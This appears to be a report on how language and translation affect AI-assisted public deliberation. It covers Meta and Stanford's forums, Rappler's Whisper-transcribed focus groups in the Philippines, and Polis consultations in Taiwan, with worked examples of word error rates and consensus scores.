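The moderators did much worse than chance in the first session of 2023. The session's four languages don't seem to explain this, even though a moderator who reads only some of them would have depended on quick translations. The second session had the same four languages, and there the moderators did better than the average list written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. De and colleagues conclude that the model's lists consistently outperform the human process. In their figures, the best of 100 lists beat the moderators in all 12 sessions, but the average list did so in only 10.

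All of this depends on the similarity scores, which are hard to interpret for the multilingual sessions. De and colleagues don't say whether they compared the questions in the original languages or in English. If they used the originals, two Portuguese questions might score as similar partly because both are in Portuguese, while any translation errors would affect scores based on English versions. They tested the scoring on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as having the same meaning or not. Three embedding models scored a same-meaning pair above a different-meaning pair about 87% of the time. The Quora pairs are in English, so this is little evidence of how well the scoring works in Hindi or Turkish. De and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't ask the participants themselves whether the scores were right.

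Even in English, a list of questions can score well on this measure and still change what participants asked. At an American event on electoral reform, one participant asked which of the proposals was the most cost-effective way to improve voting. The best GPT-4o list for that session has a question about the most cost-effective ways to implement ranked-choice voting, which assumes that proposal has already been chosen. The model may have drawn on other participants' questions, but its list received the same score (0.421) as the best selection of participants' own questions, which includes the original. Fidelity needs a separate check because the measure only shows whether a topic reached the panel.

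Since April 2025, moderators have been able to generate such lists on the platform under the name "superquestions". They can choose participants' exact questions or have a model write new ones, and the screen shows which submitted questions are most similar to each generated one. This helps trace a generated question to its sources, although a similar question is not necessarily one the model used. Exact questions are safer across languages because a translator can work from the participant's own sentence. The feature was available before the November 2025 forum, but the announcements of the forum's results don't mention whether moderators used it.

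### Live transcripts

The platform's speaking rules should help speech recognition. Usually only one microphone is on, and the software typically stores a separate recording and transcript for each turn. Gelauff and colleagues list the languages in which people have deliberated, including Japanese, Norwegian, Arabic and Nepali, but they report no transcription error rates, so nobody outside the project can tell whether a Hindi transcript is as reliable as an English one.

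A transcription error can affect the discussion while it is under way. The software uses the transcript to track which arguments a room has covered. If it fails to recognize a Turkish speaker's point about privacy, it may treat privacy as neglected and prompt the group to discuss it again. Rooms in a language with poor speech recognition would then get worse prompts than the others.

The software uses the same transcripts to detect abusive language. It gives each contribution a toxicity score and runs it through a word filter with a separate list for each language. Until 2026 the scores came from Perspective API, an outside service, which the developers then replaced with their own. Gelauff and colleagues do not report accuracy by language for either service. When a score is too high or a listed word appears, the software polls the other participants in the room and passes the result to human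 supervisors, who can bar someone from speaking. The poll is a sensible safeguard for a multilingual forum because the other participants heard the remark and know the language, which may not be true of the supervisor.

Changes to the platform's transcription affect comparisons between forums. Organizers have been able to upload corrected transcripts since March 2022. The developers moved to a newer speech recognition model in April 2025 and a month later added a way to transcribe recordings again after an event. Live transcripts from October 2023 and October 2024 therefore come from older software than those from November 2025. If Indian participants seem to give fuller reasons in 2025 than in 2024, that may be because the new model transcribed more of their words. The platform keeps the recordings, so a researcher could test this by having Hindi speakers check a sample of transcripts from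 each year against the audio.

### What language models have analysed

Goyal and colleagues' January 2026 study used survey answers from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, but they did not have language models analyse those forums' transcripts because the discussions did not match the survey questions cleanly. They had the models analyse transcripts from Shaping Our Future instead, a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities, where eight survey questions corresponded directly to the agenda.

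The models rated 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups. GPT-4 scored each statement from 1 to 5 on whether it offered new ideas and on whether it gave supporting examples or anecdotes. The newer GPT-4o classified each statement as opposing the proposal, neutral or supporting it, which is the direction part of fidelity. In rooms where average support was one point higher on this three-step scale, opinion moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the survey's scale from 0 to 10.

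To check the labels for support and opposition, four graduate students independently labelled 40 of the statements. All four agreed on only 15. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, was 0.558. For each student, Goyal and colleagues compared that student's labels and the model's labels with the average of the other three students' labels. The model was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and they tied in 114.

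This is one of the few measured checks on model analysis of discussions from the platform, and the model did well. However, the test favours cautious ratings, because "neutral" is never more than one step from the average of the other raters, while "support" can be two steps away. A model that often chose "neutral" could therefore score well even if it analysed the discussions poorly. The test could also miss speech recognition errors. If the software had dropped a "not", students reading the transcript would probably have made the same mistake as the model, and the test would have recorded agreement.

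The 40 statements were also all in English, so using the method on Meta's forums would require new raters for Portuguese, Hindi or Arabic. Averaging many statements, as Goyal and colleagues did, partly cancels random errors. But if a model regularly misclassified polite disagreement in one language as support, it would distort the results for every room in that language, and averaging more statements would not fix this.

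Less is public about how anyone drew themes from the discussions in 2024 and 2025. In its announcement of the October 2024 results, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that Meta's AI experts had begun working with it on using AI to collect themes from discussions in real time. The lab describes this as research in progress and doesn't say whether a model produced any of that forum's findings. Most of those findings concern what participants supported and could have come from the survey alone.

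Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) attributes one finding to the discussions at the November 2025 forum, that transparency and education matter for public trust in AI agents. The Stanford lab's announcement has a similar passage. Neither account states who or what identified the theme, in how many rooms it came up, or whether it was equally common in Hindi and English. Such details would normally appear in the full results reports. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the forum was also to draw on the Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project runs on another platform, Remesh. Any finding taken from those dialogues would have gone through a separate translation process.

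Both accounts of the 2025 results report that participants were cautious about AI agents for medical and financial tasks, and both keep the important qualification that participants were more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action.

After the October 2024 forum, the lab also announced calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. The organizers could use such calls to check the reported views as well, by reading them to each group in its own language and asking whether anything was wrong or missing.

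## Speech recognition in Philippine languages: the Rappler focus groups

On Stanford's platform, transcripts mainly help the software run the discussion. Rappler, a Philippine news website with one of OpenAI's ten grants, instead used a language model to draw policy ideas from transcripts. Its team found transcription errors that changed the meaning of what participants had said.

### From talk to policy ideas

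The project centred on aiDialogue, an online chat room that Rappler's chief executive, Maria Ressa, launched near Manila on September 16, 2023 (Rappler, 2023). Its moderator, "Rai", was ChatGPT with instructions to lead a focus group. Rai synthesized the participants' answers, asked follow-up questions and suggested policy ideas. The team tested the process in Iloilo, where Hiligaynon is the main language, and then invited the public to online sessions that Rappler (2023) expected to last 90 minutes.

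Participants could also share their views aloud in groups with a human moderator. Rappler wanted to include people uncomfortable with the technology and to see whether people express their views differently in speech and in writing. It used small groups of people with similar demographics, partly because this made it easier to trace a policy idea back to participants' contributions.

By October 19, 2023, the team had held 15 consultations and had 95 initial policy ideas. Four of those consultations combined human and AI moderation. The consultations continued until November, with participants from all over the Philippines. Rappler's two articles about the findings don't give the number of participants, although the grant required at least 500.

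The language model received typed comments as participants wrote them. For the human-moderated groups, the team first transcribed the discussion with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, according to Rappler's January 2024 article. Participants found these groups more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy than the chat room, but the transcription software could alter their words. People who couldn't manage a chat room could take part only in the moderated groups.

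The tool stayed in use after the grant ended. Don Kevin Hapal, Rappler's head of data and innovation, says in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* that local governments have used it to consult constituents and then drawn up policies.

### What Rappler disclosed about the errors

Rappler's team had identified language as a problem by September 2023, when the grant teams presented their work. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's informal notes on the event, lists it among the challenges in Rappler's talk.

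Rappler's first article on the findings attributes the trouble to audio from "non-native English speakers" and says some transcription errors "significantly altered the meaning of participant views". This could refer to Filipinos speaking English. The January 2024 article also mentions non-native English speakers, but it says the errors occurred in spoken Tagalog, Binisaya (usually another name for Cebuano) and Hiligaynon. Anyone planning a check would need to know which languages were affected, because errors in Hiligaynon can't be found by checking English recordings.

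Rappler found transcripts that misrepresented people. OpenAI reported the finding in milder terms, writing that Whisper's uneven performance across languages made transcription difficult in the three languages.

Neither of Rappler's articles explains how the team noticed the errors. A transcript can read well even when a word is missing, so somebody presumably compared it with the recording or with their own memory of the session. The human moderators were well placed to do this because they had heard the discussion. The articles don't say whether the team then corrected the transcripts by hand, had them translated or dropped the worst ones, and they give no error rate. They also don't say how many of the 95 policy ideas came from recorded speech, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them rests on an altered view. These details may be in Rappler's 49-page *Preliminary Report*, which was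 attached to the first article to explain how Rappler ran the experiment.

### Word error rate

To calculate a word error rate, a person transcribes a recording by hand, and software lines this reference up with the automatic transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. The rate is

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong (substituted), missing (deleted) and added (inserted) words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. Researchers often prefer it when they compare languages, because word length varies so much between them.

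Suppose a participant says in Tagalog, *Hindi dapat gamitin ng gobyerno ang AI para bantayan ang mga tao*, "The government should not use AI to monitor people." The sentence has 12 words, and the first, *hindi*, means "not". In quick speech it often shrinks to a single, easily missed syllable, *di*. The table compares a transcript that omits this word with one that misspells *gobyerno* and splits *bantayan* in two.

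| Transcript | Errors in words | Word error rate | Character error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dapat gamitin ng gobyerno ang AI para bantayan ang mga tao* | 1 missing | 8.3% | 9.4% | The government should use AI to monitor people |
| *Hindi dapat gamitin ng gobierno ang AI para ban tayan ang mga tao* | 2 wrong, 1 added | 25% | 3.1% | As spoken |

The transcript that reverses the participant's view has one-third the word error rate of the harmless one. The harmless transcript has the lower character error rate here, but only because *hindi* ("not") has five letters.

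The rate can also exceed 100%, because software can add any number of words that nobody said. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), every version of Whisper exceeded 100% on Bambara, a West African language, and the large-v3 model reached 121%. Whisper was also known to invent text in English. Engineers and researchers told the Associated Press, in an investigation republished by Fortune (2024), that they had never seen another transcription tool make up as much.

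### Why Taglish is hard

Many Filipinos speak Taglish, switching between Tagalog and English within a conversation or even a sentence. The best description of how Whisper handled Taglish at the time Rappler was using it comes from a different project. In the summer of 2023, Lim tried Whisper on interviews for an American broadcasting archive, where all the recordings with Tagalog also contained English. *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (Lim, 2023) describes the kinds of error Whisper made but reports no error rate.

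Whisper accepted only one language setting per recording. When Lim left the language open, Whisper more often translated Tagalog passages into English. Setting it to Tagalog produced more Tagalog text, but Whisper still had to process the English parts under that setting. In other places it produced English phrases that sounded like the Tagalog. Loan words add to the confusion because a sound may fit both languages and Tagalog has its own spellings, such as *eleksyon* for "election".

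Other errors produced real Tagalog words in the wrong place. *Kapatid* (sibling) appeared where the speaker had said *kasama* (together), typically after the speaker had been talking about siblings. The Tagalog phrase for "until now" ends in *ngayon*, and when Whisper dropped the first consonant it wrote *ayon*, a word that expresses approval. That is a nuisance in a family history, but in a focus group on policy it could make a participant seem to agree with something.

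Whisper was less suited to Binisaya and Hiligaynon, because it has a setting for Tagalog but none for either of them. Lim found that it wrote Tagalog when people were speaking other Philippine languages, and during one such passage the transcript repeated a single word for 90 seconds. Lim didn't know those languages and so couldn't judge the result. A Rappler employee from Manila checking a Hiligaynon transcript might also have been unable to judge it.

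Speech that mixes languages remains difficult for newer systems. *MUSCAT* (2026), a set of recorded scientific conversations between people speaking different languages, identifies this mixing as the main challenge for the models tested on it. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) ran several versions of Whisper on an interview with passages in English and varieties of Chinese. Two versions detected English as the main language and six detected Māori. One transcript changed "bowl" to "bull", which counts as a single wrong word.

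### Why later checks miss these errors

If *hindi* ("not") is missing from the transcript, a careful translator will write that the government should use AI to monitor people, and back-translation will confirm the translation. A summary may then report support for monitoring and link to that sentence, and a reviewer who follows the link will find the summary accurate. All of these checks treat the transcript as the original, so the error can be found only by listening to the recording or asking the participant.

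When Whisper translates a Tagalog passage it should have transcribed, reviewers cannot do even the ordinary translation checks, because there is no Tagalog text to compare with the English. The English may also be fluent, so a reviewer may not realize that software translated it.

The language model that reads the transcript can also introduce similar errors. *FilBench* (2025), a test of language models on Philippine languages, found that the models tend to give words shared by Tagalog and Cebuano their Tagalog meaning. *Aso*, for instance, means "smoke" in Cebuano and "dog" in Tagalog. The model could therefore produce a mistaken policy idea even from a perfect Binisaya transcript, although a Binisaya speaker could find the mistake by reading the transcript.

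### Published error rates

Whisper's accuracy already varied widely between languages when Rappler started. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reported that the large model's word error rate on the same collection of recordings was 6.4% in one language and 106% in another. Rappler did not state in its articles which version of Whisper it used.

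The most common test for comparing many languages is FLEURS, which covers 102 of them, including Filipino (the national language, based on Tagalog) and Cebuano but not Hiligaynon. Its sentences come from FLORES-101, an earlier machine translation benchmark of translated English Wikipedia text. The FLEURS team added recordings of native speakers reading the translations. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on FLEURS and, where available, Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The median character error rate across the 102 languages was 15.5%. They then trained a separate version of Whisper for each language, and the median fell to 7.6%.

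For 19 languages that Whisper doesn't support, Singh and colleagues ran the original model set to a related language, such as Spanish for Asturian. Whisper has no Cebuano setting, so a baseline score for Cebuano shows how well the model transcribes it when set to another language.

Median error rates hide the worst cases. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 has a character error rate of 1% in Spanish, Italian and Dutch but 144% in Somali and 181% in Amharic. It also describes a version adapted for Malaysian users that matches the original on English, with 3.5% of words wrong, but has a character error rate of 105% on the typical FLEURS language. A team that tested only its English recordings would miss this problem.

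Newer systems cover more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages and reports that it does much better than Whisper on the less common ones. The Bambara study also found that Meta's models did much better, and concluded that even a tiny amount of Bambara in the training data can make a very large difference. A few hours of Hiligaynon recordings might therefore improve recognition of that language a lot.

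However, FLEURS scores are a poor guide to how well a system will transcribe focus groups in any language, because people reading prepared sentences don't hesitate, interrupt a neighbour or switch to English halfway through. Error rates on less controlled speech can be high even where Whisper is well trained. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) tested it on videos in seven languages and found word error rates mostly between 25% and 30% before any adaptation. A good FLEURS score in Filipino or Cebuano would therefore justify trying a system on a consultation, but not trusting its transcripts.

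### What a sufficient check would involve

An organizer in Rappler's position would need a random sample of recorded statements in each language, with Taglish and accented English as separate categories. Native speakers would transcribe the sample without seeing the software's version, because a fluent automatic transcript influences what people hear. Comparing the two versions gives a word error rate for each category. A single average could hide bad results in Hiligaynon behind good ones in English.

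To score the meaning as well, a native speaker would mark whether the participant was for or against in each statement, how strongly, and on what conditions, once from the hand-made transcript and once from the automatic one. Ideally, different people would mark the two transcripts, and two people would mark some statements from the same transcript to show how often they disagree anyway. The organizer could then publish, for example, that the software reversed the position in 6 of 300 statements and lost a condition in 20.

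The sample has to be fairly large because reversals may be rare. If a check of *n* randomly chosen statements finds no reversals, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That limit is 10% for 30 statements and 1% for 300. Serious failures can also be concentrated in a few clips. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 1% of the clips accounted for 27 percentage points of word error rate. Software can search all the transcripts for the most obvious failures, such as a phrase repeated for a minute, even if nobody on the team speaks the language.

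Adjusting the software cannot replace this check. The same work compared five versions of Whisper and found none that both avoided inventing text from noise and transcribed speech accurately. Versions that invented less also deleted more of what people had said, and a deleted *hindi* ("not") is harder to notice than an invented sentence.

Cortico's *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper on Community Conversations* (2023) calls hand transcription very expensive. Even so, Cortico, which helps communities record and analyse their conversations, relied on it and used software mainly for temporary transcripts and the timing of words. Rappler had held only four combined sessions by October 19. If they were as long as the online ones, they came to about six hours of recordings, few enough to transcribe entirely by hand.

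## Voting on translated statements: Polis in Taiwan

Polis keeps each statement as its author typed it, so it avoids the speech recognition errors that occurred in Rappler's focus groups. But someone who reads a statement in translation may be voting on a claim its author didn't make, and Polis counts that vote together with all the others.

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) traces Polis back to 2012 and says that it became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. Gelauff collected data from 271 consultations, called conversations on Polis, and analysed 119 in detail. The study does not deal with translation, but its explanation of what happens to a vote also applies to votes on mistranslated statements.

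### From a statement to a consensus score

The organizer writes a few statements to start the conversation, a median of 23 in Gelauff's collection. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit one of their own, up to 140 characters long. Depending on the settings, others can vote on it immediately or only once the organizer approves it. In Gelauff's toy example, about whether cats or dogs make the better pet, "Cats require less care" is an ordinary statement, while "I currently own a cat" is a meta-statement, which helps people interpret the results but doesn't affect the grouping.

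The votes go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty, because the median conversation has 128 statements and participants typically vote on about 33. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. If 24 people agree with a statement and 6 disagree, the average is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6, and Polis enters 0.6 for everyone who has not voted on it.

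The software then turns the table into a map. With 128 statements, each participant is a point with 128 coordinates. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these points differ most. These become the map's axes, and people who voted alike appear close together. Grossi objects that this method is not meant for binary data such as agree-or-disagree votes.

Polis forms the groups using *k*-means clustering. It places *k* centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its participants and repeats this until the groups settle. It considers two to five groups, never one, so it divides even a public that broadly agrees. About three quarters of the conversations ended with two groups. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number of groups matched the published number in only 70 of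 112 conversations. One reason is that Polis starts each calculation from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome.

Group-informed consensus is the score that Polis uses to find statements with support in every group. If *A* people in a group agree with a statement and *N* people in the group voted on it, Polis estimates the group's support as

*P* = (*A* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

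and multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the non-profit organization that maintains the software, explains the two added numbers. They set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme value.

The score multiplies the groups' levels of support, so one group that opposes a statement can keep its score low however much the others support it. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. Support of 80% in every group gives about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different conversations are hard to compare.

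### Who translates, and who can correct it

Polis has two kinds of text to translate. Volunteers translate the interface, whose buttons and instructions are the same in every conversation. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Community Contributed Translations*, the organization runs each submission through Google Translate as a "sanity check" against deliberate sabotage. This rough form of back-translation would catch an insult in place of "Agree", but probably not a "Pass" button whose wording suggests indifference more than uncertainty. A mistake like that would affect the votes on every statement.

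The Computational Democracy Project's *Translations* lists 20 versions of the interface as of August 2022. They include traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, but not Taiwanese, Hakka or any of Taiwan's Indigenous languages.

Polis can use Google's software to translate participants' statements if the people running the server switch this on. According to the Polis configuration guide, the software translates submitted comments into the participant's language "as detected by the browser's language", so a Hakka speaker whose phone is set to Mandarin would get Mandarin. The guide also instructs organizers to have the interface translated by hand into the participants' languages first, which nobody had yet done for Hakka in 2022.

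The software also has to detect each statement's language. People can write both Taiwanese and Hakka in Chinese characters, so the software could plausibly mistake a short statement in either for Mandarin. It might then show Mandarin readers the untranslated text, or translate the statement for English readers as if it were Mandarin.

The guide does not describe a check on the translations, or explain whether voters can see the original beside the translation or whether a moderator can correct a bad one. An organizer could find out by reading the public code or running a trial conversation in two browsers. This is worth doing because a bilingual voter can notice an error only if both versions are on the screen.

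Organizers have little power over the original text either. Gelauff found that they can accept or reject a statement but cannot edit it, even to fix a typo. To reword it, they have to reject it and submit a replacement, which starts without any votes. This is a poor remedy for a mistranslation, because the original may be clear and rejecting it takes it away from the people who understood it.

Software could also change a statement before anyone votes on it. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described experiments in which a language model suggests more constructive wording to someone posting in anger. Tang said that this reduces the amount of toxic material moderators have to delete but introduces its own bias, which was why Polis had not made it the default. Rewording also risks understating how strongly people hold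 a view. For example, a furious taxi driver who accepts a polite version of his statement will look less opposed than he is.

### How one bad translation spreads

Suppose someone writes, "Ride apps may charge more at rush hour if they show the fare first." There are two groups of 50 voters. The first group reads the original, and 45 people agree. The second reads a translation, and if it is faithful, 40 people agree. The score is

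46/52 × 41/52 ≈ 0.70

Now suppose the translation omits the condition about showing the fare. Only 20 people in the second group agree that apps may simply charge more, and the score falls to

46/52 × 21/52 ≈ 0.36

A statement that only 30 people in each group supported would get nearly the same score. The two groups hold compatible views on rush-hour fares, but the results page presents the subject as divisive.

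| What voters read | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Condition missing, all its readers in the second group | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 65% | 0.36 |
| Condition missing, its readers spread evenly over both groups | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65% | 0.41 |

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the statement had no condition and a translator's softer wording raised agreement in the second group from 20 to 40, the score would rise from 0.36 to 0.70, and a real disagreement would look like common ground. This may well be the worse error, because people are more likely to act on an apparent consensus than on an apparent dispute.

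In Taiwan the ranking could determine which statements officials had to answer. Tang told OpenAI that an organizer could promise in advance to answer the ten statements with the highest group-informed consensus, or every statement with more than 85% support. A speaker in a conversation on SayIt, an online archive of transcripts, gives another rule for two groups. A statement needs as many supporters as the whole larger group plus half the smaller one, which is 75% if the groups are equal. Under this rule, the statement about fares passes with 85% support when translated faithfully, but fails with 65% when the translation drops its condition. Officials who had promised to answer only statements that passed would then not have to discuss it.

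The effect can be larger when few people read the translation. For example, if 90 of the 95 voters in a majority group agree with a statement, and so do all five voters in a separate group that speaks another language, the score is 91/97 × 6/7 ≈ 0.80. If a mistranslation leaves only one of the five in favour, the score drops to 91/97 × 2/7 ≈ 0.27, although overall support only falls from 95% to 91%. Polis uses this scoring so that a majority can't simply outvote small groups, but it also makes the score very sensitive to errors in the language with the fewest speakers, which is often the one that translation software handles worst.

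A bad translation can even hide a statement from people who would have read the original. Polis picks the next statement for each participant at random, but gives some a greater chance than others. Gelauff derived the weight from the code:

priority = [(1 − *p*)(*E* + 1)*a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of responses so far, *p* and *a* are the shares of passes and agreements (again with 1 added to each count and 2 to the total), and *E* is larger for statements that separate the groups. Suppose four of the first five voters would agree with a faithful translation and one would disagree, but a confusing translation produces one agreement, one disagreement and three passes. If *E* is the same, (1 − *p*)*a* falls from 30/49 to 6/49, and after squaring, the statement has one twenty-fifth of the weight it should have. Fewer people will then see it in any language, so its low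 weight takes a long time to correct.

This mechanism did not always operate. Polis gave all statements an equal chance until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Other versions of the software, including the Taiwanese one, may work differently.

If many statements are badly translated into the same language, the groups may become unreliable. Readers of that language would all vote unusually on the same statements. Principal component analysis picks up shared differences like these, so one axis of the map could separate voters by language. The map would then appear to show two camps with different opinions about ride-hailing, even though they differed mainly in which text they had read.

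### Which Taiwanese consultations crossed languages

Taiwan used Polis for a national dispute in 2015, when Uber's arrival led to protests by taxi drivers. (Gelauff dates this consultation to 2018, but Tang, who worked on it, gives 2015.) The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process that grew out of a hackathon by g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers. Tang credits vTaiwan with half a dozen laws and regulations.

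The Uber conversation began with nine statements. Three were profile questions, such as whether the participant had taken an Uber. The ministers of transport, finance and the economy each chose a statement of their own position. The organizers drew up one statement each for the taxi union, Uber and the drivers' co-operatives, based on public posts and opinion articles. These were a kind of summary, and the ministers had more control over their statements than the taxi drivers did. Tang does not mention asking the three groups to approve the wording.

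According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, the votes showed that Uber, taxi drivers and passengers agreed on most issues. Tang says that this gave the government the legitimacy to hold Uber to account, and that Uber became part of a taxi fleet but kept its variable prices.

Tang's remarks to OpenAI, made before the assemblies of summer 2023, are the best evidence on the language of these consultations. Taiwan has 20 national languages, including Mandarin, Taiwanese, Hakka and 16 Indigenous languages, but Tang said that it could not reliably run a deliberation across them and that "everybody's forced to think in Mandarin". This suggests that vTaiwan avoided translation by working only in Mandarin, so people who think in Hakka or Amis had to translate for themselves. Stanford's discussion rooms also use one language each, but Stanford offers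 rooms in different languages.

Tang's example was marriage equality. Some Indigenous nations are matriarchies, Tang said, and they discuss the subject in a completely different way. Even if a Mandarin statement about marriage were translated accurately, these voters could be judging an idea that assumes a family structure different from their own.

Language models did not solve this problem at the time. Tang said that GPT-4 worked in only one of the 20 languages and that using it in Polis would make the injustice worse by reinforcing the bias towards Mandarin. Tang offered to put OpenAI in touch with people working to preserve Taiwanese, and later announced a centre for evaluating AI that would work with the national languages. The National Institute of Cyber Security, which Tang chaired, was also developing translation tests for AI systems. An organizer could use such tests to decide whether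 a model is good enough to try, but the tests would not check the statements in any particular consultation.

As one safeguard, Tang promised to visit in person when a dispute mainly concerned southern Taiwan or a remote island. Tang would spend a day or two there, learning from local people what their statements meant and answering the most widely supported ones point by point. Such conversations may reveal misunderstandings that comparing two texts would miss, though Tang doesn't say how many these trips uncovered.

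Two earlier consultations are more likely to have involved translation, because people from other countries took part. In *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a 2023 speech, Tang describes the AIT@40 Digital Dialogues of 2019, named after the fortieth anniversary of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. They collected ideas from across the Indo-Pacific for closer defence, economic and personal ties between Taiwan and the United States. In 2020 Taiwan used Polis to discuss contact tracing and other pandemic measures, with what Tang calls "avid global participation", and programmers in several countries developed the ideas at hackathons.

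The speech does not give the number of participants or statements in either case, or the languages people used. Everyone may have written in English, which would have required no translation but would have favoured Taiwanese people with good English. The organizers may have run separate conversations in English and Mandarin and compared the results afterwards, in which case someone had to match statements across the two. Or people may have voted on Google's translations of each other's statements, in which case the errors described above could have occurred. The question has some practical importance for 2019 because Tang says both governments swiftly carried out the ideas.

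The first alignment assembly, held in March 2023 during the Summit for Democracy, also brought together people from different countries. Participants included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. On Polis, they split sharply over whether people who warn about AI safety are merely adding to the hype, but broadly agreed that deepfakes and election disinformation were short-term risks. Tang doesn't say what language they used, though English seems likely for such a group.

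For the assemblies in Taiwan itself, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced an online dialogue called "Democratizing AI Futures". Tang told OpenAI that only people who had submitted a vision of life with AI in 2040, written as an imaginary news report, would be invited to the Polis survey. This requirement was meant to improve the quality of the statements, but it also favoured people comfortable writing in the language of the competition. The conversation ran throughout July 2023 and set the agenda for face-to-face workshops.

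It took place on polis.tw, a modified copy of Polis maintained by a team at the National Institute of Cyber Security. Tang's speech names two additions: a sign-on system that verified that participants were real people, and a separate tool, Talk to the City, that summarized and translated their opinions. That translation helps people read the results, but neither the speech nor the announcement mentions translated statements on the voting screen. The overview by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs does not discuss language.

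| Consultation | Participants, as Tang describes them | Language of statements | Results Tang reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Uber, taxi drivers, passengers and others | Probably Mandarin | Agreement on most issues, then regulation of Uber |
| AIT@40 Digital Dialogues, 2019 | People across the Indo-Pacific | Not given | Ideas that Taiwan and the United States carried out |
| Pandemic measures, 2020 | People from many countries | Not given | Ideas for hackathons |
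| Alignment assembly at the Summit for Democracy, March 2023 | An international group | Probably English | Shared concern about deepfakes and disinformation |
| Democratizing AI Futures, July 2023 | People who had entered the competition | Probably Mandarin | Agenda for workshops |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences. Tang's accounts also don't give the number of statements or report a measured check on translation, though fuller records of the individual consultations may contain both.

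### A test with bilingual voters

An organizer can test Polis statements the way researchers test survey questions, by randomly showing each bilingual voter either the original or the translation. If 80% agree with the original and 40% with the translation, the translation is at fault. The test may understate the problem, because bilingual people can make sense of a clumsy translation more easily than people who speak only one language.

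The standard data files from Polis are not enough for this. As Gelauff describes them, they record who voted, when, on which statement and how, but not the language in which the voter read it. The organizer would need to log which language version each voter saw. A makeshift solution is to add a meta-statement such as "I am reading these statements in translation" and compare voters who agree with it to those who disagree, though voters would not be randomly assigned to the two groups.

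Low vote counts also limit what the test can detect. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 79 votes per statement, and about half of all statements drew fewer than ten votes from people other than their author. Even with 79 bilingual voters, half of them seeing each version, the difference between two versions with about 80% support would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. The test would detect the missing condition in the example above, which lowered support by 40 points, but not a slightly colder tone. Testing all 128 statements at the usual 5% level would also produce about six false alarms. It makes more sense to test only the statements the organizer plans to report as consensus and a few that score surprisingly badly.

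A simpler version needs no new software. The organizer turns off automatic translation, enters the original and its translation as separate statements, and invites only bilingual people. Each person votes on both, and the organizer counts how many agree with one and disagree with the other. Repeating a few statements in slightly different words in the same language would show how often people contradict themselves even without translation.

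This works only in a small conversation. In those where the supply of statements is limited, Gelauff found that the median participant voted on 93% of them, so about 86% of people would see both versions of any pair. In open-ended conversations the median was 15%, and only around 2% would see both. (These figures assume that seeing one version doesn't affect the chance of seeing the other.)

Counting passes is an easier way to spot possible translation problems. In Gelauff's data, the statements that organizers rejected drew significantly more passes than comparable statements, but not significantly more disagreement. People often pass when they can't tell what a statement means. If readers of one language pass on a statement much more often than other voters, a bilingual person should check the translation.

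### Short statements and better wordings

Supporters of Polis can argue that its design already reduces the problem. A statement of at most 140 characters should be easier to translate than a speech. Polis also asks that each statement stand alone, so it should not use "he" or "that proposal" to refer to something another person said. At two minutes per statement, a bilingual volunteer could check all 128 statements in the median conversation in a little over four hours, far less work than checking hours of discussion.

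Short statements give the translator less context than longer texts, where the next sentence can clarify an ambiguous word. The Mandarin word *kěyǐ* can express permission or ability, so a statement that platforms should be allowed to raise fares may appear in English as "Platforms can raise fares". Someone who opposes higher fares might well agree with the English version, taking "can" to mean that platforms are able to raise them.

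The 140-character limit also restricts English speakers more than Mandarin speakers, because Mandarin fits much more meaning into the same space. A Mandarin speaker has room for a reason and two conditions, while an English speaker has to choose among them. Some meaning is therefore lost before any translation, mostly from statements written in English.

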